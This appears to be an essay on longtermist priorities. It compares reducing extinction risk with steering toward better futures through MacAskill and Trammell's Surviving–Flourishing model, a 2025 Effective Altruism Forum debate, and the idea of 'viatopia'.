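Tyler John, a philosopher and grantmaker, offered a more extreme example in the symposium. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of extinction and the best futures are a thousand times as good as the one we would get by default. Preventing extinction would multiply expected value by 10, while guaranteeing the best future if we survive would multiply it by 1,000. (John gave the second figure as 100, apparently by comparing it with a world that was already certain to survive.) This again compares solving each problem completely. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global pause in AI development, replied that we could reach the best future only by aligning a superintelligent AI, and that nobody has shown that this is possible. He also thought that if extinction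 is both likely and near, steering will not have time to work.

### Which worlds an action saves

When we multiply Surviving by Flourishing, we assume the extra worlds we save are as good as the average surviving world. They may be worse, because a world that needs saving is probably badly run in other ways.

MacAskill and Trammell suppose that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. Flourishing is 19 per cent in the well-run world and 1 per cent in the badly run one, an average of 10 per cent. The risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent in the well-run world and 38 per cent in the badly run one. If somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the chance that the world is badly run is 0.38/(0.38 + 0.02) = 95 per cent. The expected value of the rescued future is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.9 per cent, about a fifth of the 10 per cent average.

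The discount applies to actions that remove the same fraction of the risk everywhere, such as a vaccine that stops one pandemic in ten. An action that lowered the risk by one percentage point in both worlds would save good and bad worlds equally often, so the discount would disappear. MacAskill and Trammell also mention an opposing consideration. If the same hardware can in principle do far more computing than it does today, AI takeover is more likely, but a good future could also contain more value. Preventing a takeover would then tend to save the more valuable worlds. They think the discount is the stronger consideration, but call this debatable.

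Extinction may also be less bad than it seems, because another civilisation could replace ours. MacAskill and Trammell think that if humans alone died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilisation. They also think that if no civilisation from Earth settled our part of the universe, there is about an even chance that aliens would. If a replacement would do as well as we would, the possibility of one lowers the value of A. Mogensen doubts the first estimate because he finds it plausible that our kind of cumulative technological culture was an evolutionary accident.

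### What relabelling changes

If *v* is 0.01, someone might call ordinary futures existential catastrophes and conclude that B therefore reduces existential risk. We can work out how this affects the comparison.

If only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, the risk is 20 per cent. A lowers it to 19 per cent, while B does not change it but raises the value of survival. If ordinary futures also count, only a near-best future avoids catastrophe. The chance of such a future is 8 per cent, so the risk is 92 per cent. A lowers it to 91.9 per cent and B lowers it to 90.4 per cent. Someone who wants to minimise existential risk should therefore choose A under the first definition and B under the second.

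The benefits have not changed. B removes 1.6 percentage points of the wider risk and each avoided catastrophe gains 0.99, so B adds 0.0158. A still adds 0.0011, though a little of that now comes from replacing extinction with a milder catastrophe. These totals show which action is better. The money available to B from a budget reserved for "existential risk" could double or vanish without anyone learning anything new about the world.

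The definition of Surviving creates a similar problem. MacAskill and Trammell count a future as near-worthless if its value is within 0.001 of zero. With the probabilities above, if *v* is 0.0011 and any ordinary future is locked in by 2100, Surviving is 80 per cent and Flourishing is about 10 per cent, so nearly all the room for improvement is in Flourishing. If *v* is instead 0.0009, ordinary futures fall below the threshold, so Surviving drops to 8 per cent and Flourishing rises to almost 100 per cent. Nearly all the room for improvement is then in Surviving, although the prospects are practically identical. The formula works well when few futures are close to the threshold, but on views with very narrow targets, most of them may be below it.

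MacAskill and Trammell avoid one such trap. If a worthless AI civilisation spread through space and displaced aliens who would have done some good, its effect on the universe would be strongly negative instead of near zero. By their definition, this would then count as surviving, so preventing it would count as work on Flourishing. They change the baseline in this case so that they don't win the argument by reclassifying work against AI takeover.

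### When fixing one thing still leaves failure

The idea that a future's value is the product of many factors may weaken the case for steering as well as support it. A forum commenter argued that any improvement would still leave many other factors wrong, so making the future ten times better might only move it from a ten-billionth of the best to a billionth. The commenter would rather protect worlds where things are already likely to go right, for example by preventing a permanent dictatorship from disrupting a society that would otherwise converge on what is good.

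Suppose a surviving society has a 10 per cent chance of being on course for a near-best future. If it is on course, there is a 20 per cent risk that a dictator diverts it into something worthless. If it is not, its future is worth a ten-billionth of the best. Reducing the risk of dictatorship from 20 to 18 per cent adds 0.002 of the best future's value in expectation, while making all those low-value futures ten times better adds less than a billionth.

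MacAskill replied that the force of the objection depends on the number of factors. He accepts it if there are a hundred, but thinks steering may still do a lot if there are five. If each of five factors has an independent 50 per cent chance of going right, and the future is worthless unless all of them do, its expected value is 1/32 of what it would be if all went right. Guaranteeing one factor raises this to 1/16, a gain of about 0.03. With a hundred factors, guaranteeing one also doubles the expected value, but the gain is less than 10⁻³⁰. Steering could also do a great deal of good in a world that already had every factor right except one, provided that people could tell which one was missing.

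He also pointed out that we might make the factors go right or wrong together. If all five succeeded or failed as a group, the chance of complete success would rise from 1/32 to 1/2, even though no single factor would be more likely to go right. Better ways of making collective decisions might have this effect. This brings him close to the commenter, who also favours improving the general conditions for getting things right over fixing mistakes one at a time. Preventing a dictatorship that people would survive is also steering. The objection is therefore a good argument about which steering to do, but it gives less reason to return to working on survival alone.

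MacAskill adds that the commenter's comparison holds if a good outcome is likely because people will converge on the right values, but not if it is easy merely because value has a low ceiling. Reaching a near-best future on a low-ceiling view might be a smaller achievement than a slight improvement on a linear view, and deciding this again requires an exchange rate between the two views.

### Improving the course we are on

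In April 2026, the Forum returned to the series with Tremlett's *Better Futures Highlight Week* (2026), which included a thread for questions to Fin Moorhouse. A reader there suggested that society is more like a ship drifting through better and worse waters than one bound for an island. Since Forethought itself thinks the ship will probably miss the island, the reader would accept that and improve the ship so that it moves reliably towards better waters.

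We can add this to the earlier comparison as action C, which raises the value of ordinary futures. Starting from a *v* of 0.01, C matches B if it raises *v* to about 0.032. Tripling the value of ordinary futures may be easier than adding two points to *p*, and it helps in nine out of ten surviving worlds. But if *v* is 10⁻²², as it may be for common-sense utopia on a linear view, even making ordinary futures a million times better adds almost nothing. The reader's plan therefore makes sense for people who think that many future worlds lie between worthless and near-best and that we can influence which one we get.

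Moorhouse agrees that the island picture is misleading if it suggests that only arrival matters. He also accepts that the plan with the highest chance of a great future might be a bad one, such as handing all power to one group and hoping it goes well. He treats asking whether an action makes great futures more likely as a rule of thumb for raising expected value, and thinks someone can reject a desperate gamble as wrong even if it has the highest expected value. He hopes that aiming for the best and improving the default will lead to much the same actions in practice, since concentrated power looks bad for both.

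Improving the world and steering it toward an ideal could also conflict. Gerald Gaus's book *The Tyranny of the Ideal* discusses cases where the nearest improvement lies in the opposite direction from the ideal. For someone with a linear view, a permanent constitution that guaranteed common-sense utopia would be an example, because it would make life better for everyone alive but could rule out nearly everything that person hopes for.

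### The debate of March 2025

During *Existential Choices Debate Week*, from 17 to 23 March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum asked its users whether they agreed with a statement about where extra effort does more good "on the margin". According to the statement, making "our extinction" less likely is a better aim than improving the futures in which we survive. Notes in the *Discussion Thread* explained that "on the margin" referred to the next talented person or funder with no prior preference, and "our" to all intelligent life originating on Earth. The notes also excluded reducing extinction risk as a way of increasing value. The Forum's *Best of* post showed the final vote in an image and gave no figures in the text.

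Even an exact tally would be hard to interpret, because most work against AI takeover counted as steering under the definition of "our". If AI systems killed everyone and built their own civilisation, intelligent life from Earth would still survive. One voter disagreed with the statement despite believing that existential risk from AI deserved most of the attention. Another ignored the definition and agreed. Midway through the week, Tremlett considered changing the definition so that a takeover by AI without moral value would count as extinction.

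Participants in the symposium also disagreed about how likely extinction was. Moorhouse put it well below 1 per cent this century, which limits how much anyone can gain by preventing it. MacAskill saw a roughly 1 to 5 per cent chance of passing a point this century after which extinction would be inevitable. Colbourn thought extinction about 90 per cent likely without a moratorium on superintelligence, partly because he did not expect AI successors to matter morally. MacAskill proposed asking about four aims instead: ensuring there is a future at all, making human-controlled futures better, making AI-controlled futures better, and making human control more likely. These questions would have been clearer, because someone can care a great deal about keeping humans in control but very little about asteroid impacts.

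Many voters who favoured survival doubted that steering was tractable, while others had moral reasons. One observed that visions of the future that would have seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad now, and that more moral views recommend survival than recommend any particular plan for what comes after. Another noted that securing 5 per cent more of the universe for utilitarian aims leaves 5 per cent less for everyone else.

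OscarD, who also took part in the symposium, concluded from this that survival is easier to work on because it attracts a broader coalition, but that its popularity also makes steering more neglected. MacAskill accepted the framing and thought neglectedness mattered more. David Moss added that people judge specific projects as well as abstract aims, so promoting democracy might be more popular than reducing risk from AI, though he said his initial research did not suggest it was.

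The moral version of the worry counts heavily against steering towards one group's ideal, but much less against work that leaves later generations free to choose. It can even be a reason for steering, because if we don't trust our present vision of the future, we also have a reason to stop anyone from making theirs permanent.

### If survival might be bad

Several voters thought the future might contain more suffering than happiness, in which case increasing the chance of survival would make things worse in expectation. The Surviving–Flourishing model excludes this possibility by assumption.

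To see how much the assumption matters, suppose that some ordinary futures are replaced by ones as full of bad things as the best futures are of good things. If *p* is 0.1, *v* is 0.01, and bads and goods are weighted equally, Flourishing stays positive until the chance of such a future, given survival, reaches about 11 per cent. MacAskill estimates that, allowing for moral uncertainty, bads like suffering should get 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods like happiness. With those weights, the limit falls to between 2.7 and 1.1 per cent. If *v* is 0.8 instead, the same weights put the limit between 17 and 7.6 per cent, because ordinary futures contribute much more good.

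Fussy views therefore make the value of survival smaller and more precarious, but they don't support working for extinction. A voter who thought the future was bad on average still refused to work for extinction, because it would mean breaking rules such as those against lying and killing. The natural response is to steer away from terrible futures. With a weight of 4, shifting one percentage point of probability from terrible futures to ordinary ones adds 0.032, about twice as much as B. This gain doesn't require Flourishing to be positive, so pessimists and optimists could both support the shift.

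MacAskill nevertheless suspects that making good futures better is usually the higher priority. He expects people to miss opportunities for good more often than they create astronomical suffering, and he thinks such suffering is hard to prevent. He says he is far from certain, and the small limits above are a reason to share his doubt.

### Why the authors reject seeking power

If the target is narrow and other people won't converge on it, taking control oneself seems the obvious way to reach it. John said in the symposium that, to oversimplify, changes to humanity's trajectory just are long-term power grabs by people with particular values. He believes that at most a handful of people share his exact values, and that humanity will by default achieve about a millionth of the value it could. MacAskill asked whether John would prefer a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance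 of his own ideal to letting MacAskill optimise everything. John replied that by his own standards it looked as though he should put vastly more weight on his own judgement.

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider one scenario in which beings with different preferences almost never converge, even under good conditions, and another in which many humans, AIs and aliens do. They think it less plausible that humans would converge with one another and with nobody else. If the target is very narrow, shared human preferences are too weak to make everyone converge on it. Convergence would have to come from something about the world itself, such as better arguments for the truth, and that would probably lead other minds to converge too.

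Moorhouse and MacAskill then compare what one person could do in each scenario. If nobody converges, someone with a billionth of all power might expect the future to have a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if they controlled everything. Increasing that power a hundredfold over a lifetime would raise the figure to a millionth. If convergence is broad, with Surviving at 80 per cent and Flourishing at 10 per cent, the same person would add as much value by raising Surviving by one in a hundred thousand or Flourishing by slightly more than one in a million. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that someone who devoted their life to the problem could achieve more than that, so people should mostly act as if broad convergence were possible.

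Their calculation assumes that a perfect future is worth the same in both scenarios. MacAskill also says that he would care less about the outcome if nobody converged, which they call a much more debatable reason. The conclusion depends even more on how much power someone could gain. For a person who could go from a thousandth of all power to a tenth, the same reasoning gives a gain of about 0.1 in the scenario without convergence, which is more than almost anyone could achieve by other means. The argument is therefore convincing for ordinary people but weakest for the few who might take control. We need other reasons to restrain those few, such as the wrong they would do to everyone else and the likelihood that they are mistaken about what is best.

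### Viatopia and grand challenges

MacAskill says that we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, so committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself to a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. In such a society, existential risk would plausibly be very low, many moral views could flourish, many futures would remain open, and people would make major decisions through careful reflection. Viatopia could take the form of a "long reflection", in which humanity works out what to do before doing anything irreversible.

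Viatopia partly answers the objection that survival is easier to agree on, because people with opposing ideals can all want to keep their own ideal possible. But they may disagree about how much risk to accept to keep options open. If viatopia offers a 50 per cent chance of a near-best future, and otherwise an ordinary one, if humanity survives, someone with a *v* of 0.01 should prefer it to guaranteed common-sense utopia even at a 98 per cent risk of extinction. Someone with a *v* of 0.8 should prefer it only if the risk is below 11 per cent. Both could support viatopia if it were safe.

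Viatopia, like Cotton-Barratt's good reflective governance, is hard to recognise until we know what leads a society to find the right values and act on them. If people would still disagree however long they reflected, a society could have every feature on MacAskill's list and still have little chance of a near-best future.

*Beyond Existential Risk* offers a more immediate agenda in its "grand challenges", which have a threshold of a 0.1 per cent change in expected value. If *p* is 0.1 and *v* is 0.01, raising the chance of survival from 80 to 80.08 per cent would meet that threshold, as would raising *p* from 10 to about 10.01 per cent. A pandemic that threatened everyone and a treaty on the ownership of space could both qualify, so nobody has to decide whether survival or steering matters more before listing the challenges.

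MacAskill's list of promising work includes preventing extreme concentrations of power, giving advanced AI good and reflective values as well as making it correctable, and improving decisions about space and the rights of digital beings. When a symposium participant asked what people would do differently if they favoured one side, OscarD found it surprisingly hard to think of important examples. Handling the arrival of superintelligence with more care and wisdom would make survival more likely and the surviving futures better. He did find some differences in narrower fields. Someone focused on extinction should care more about asteroids, supervolcanoes and methods of keeping AI under control, while someone focused on steering should care more about the treatment of digital minds.
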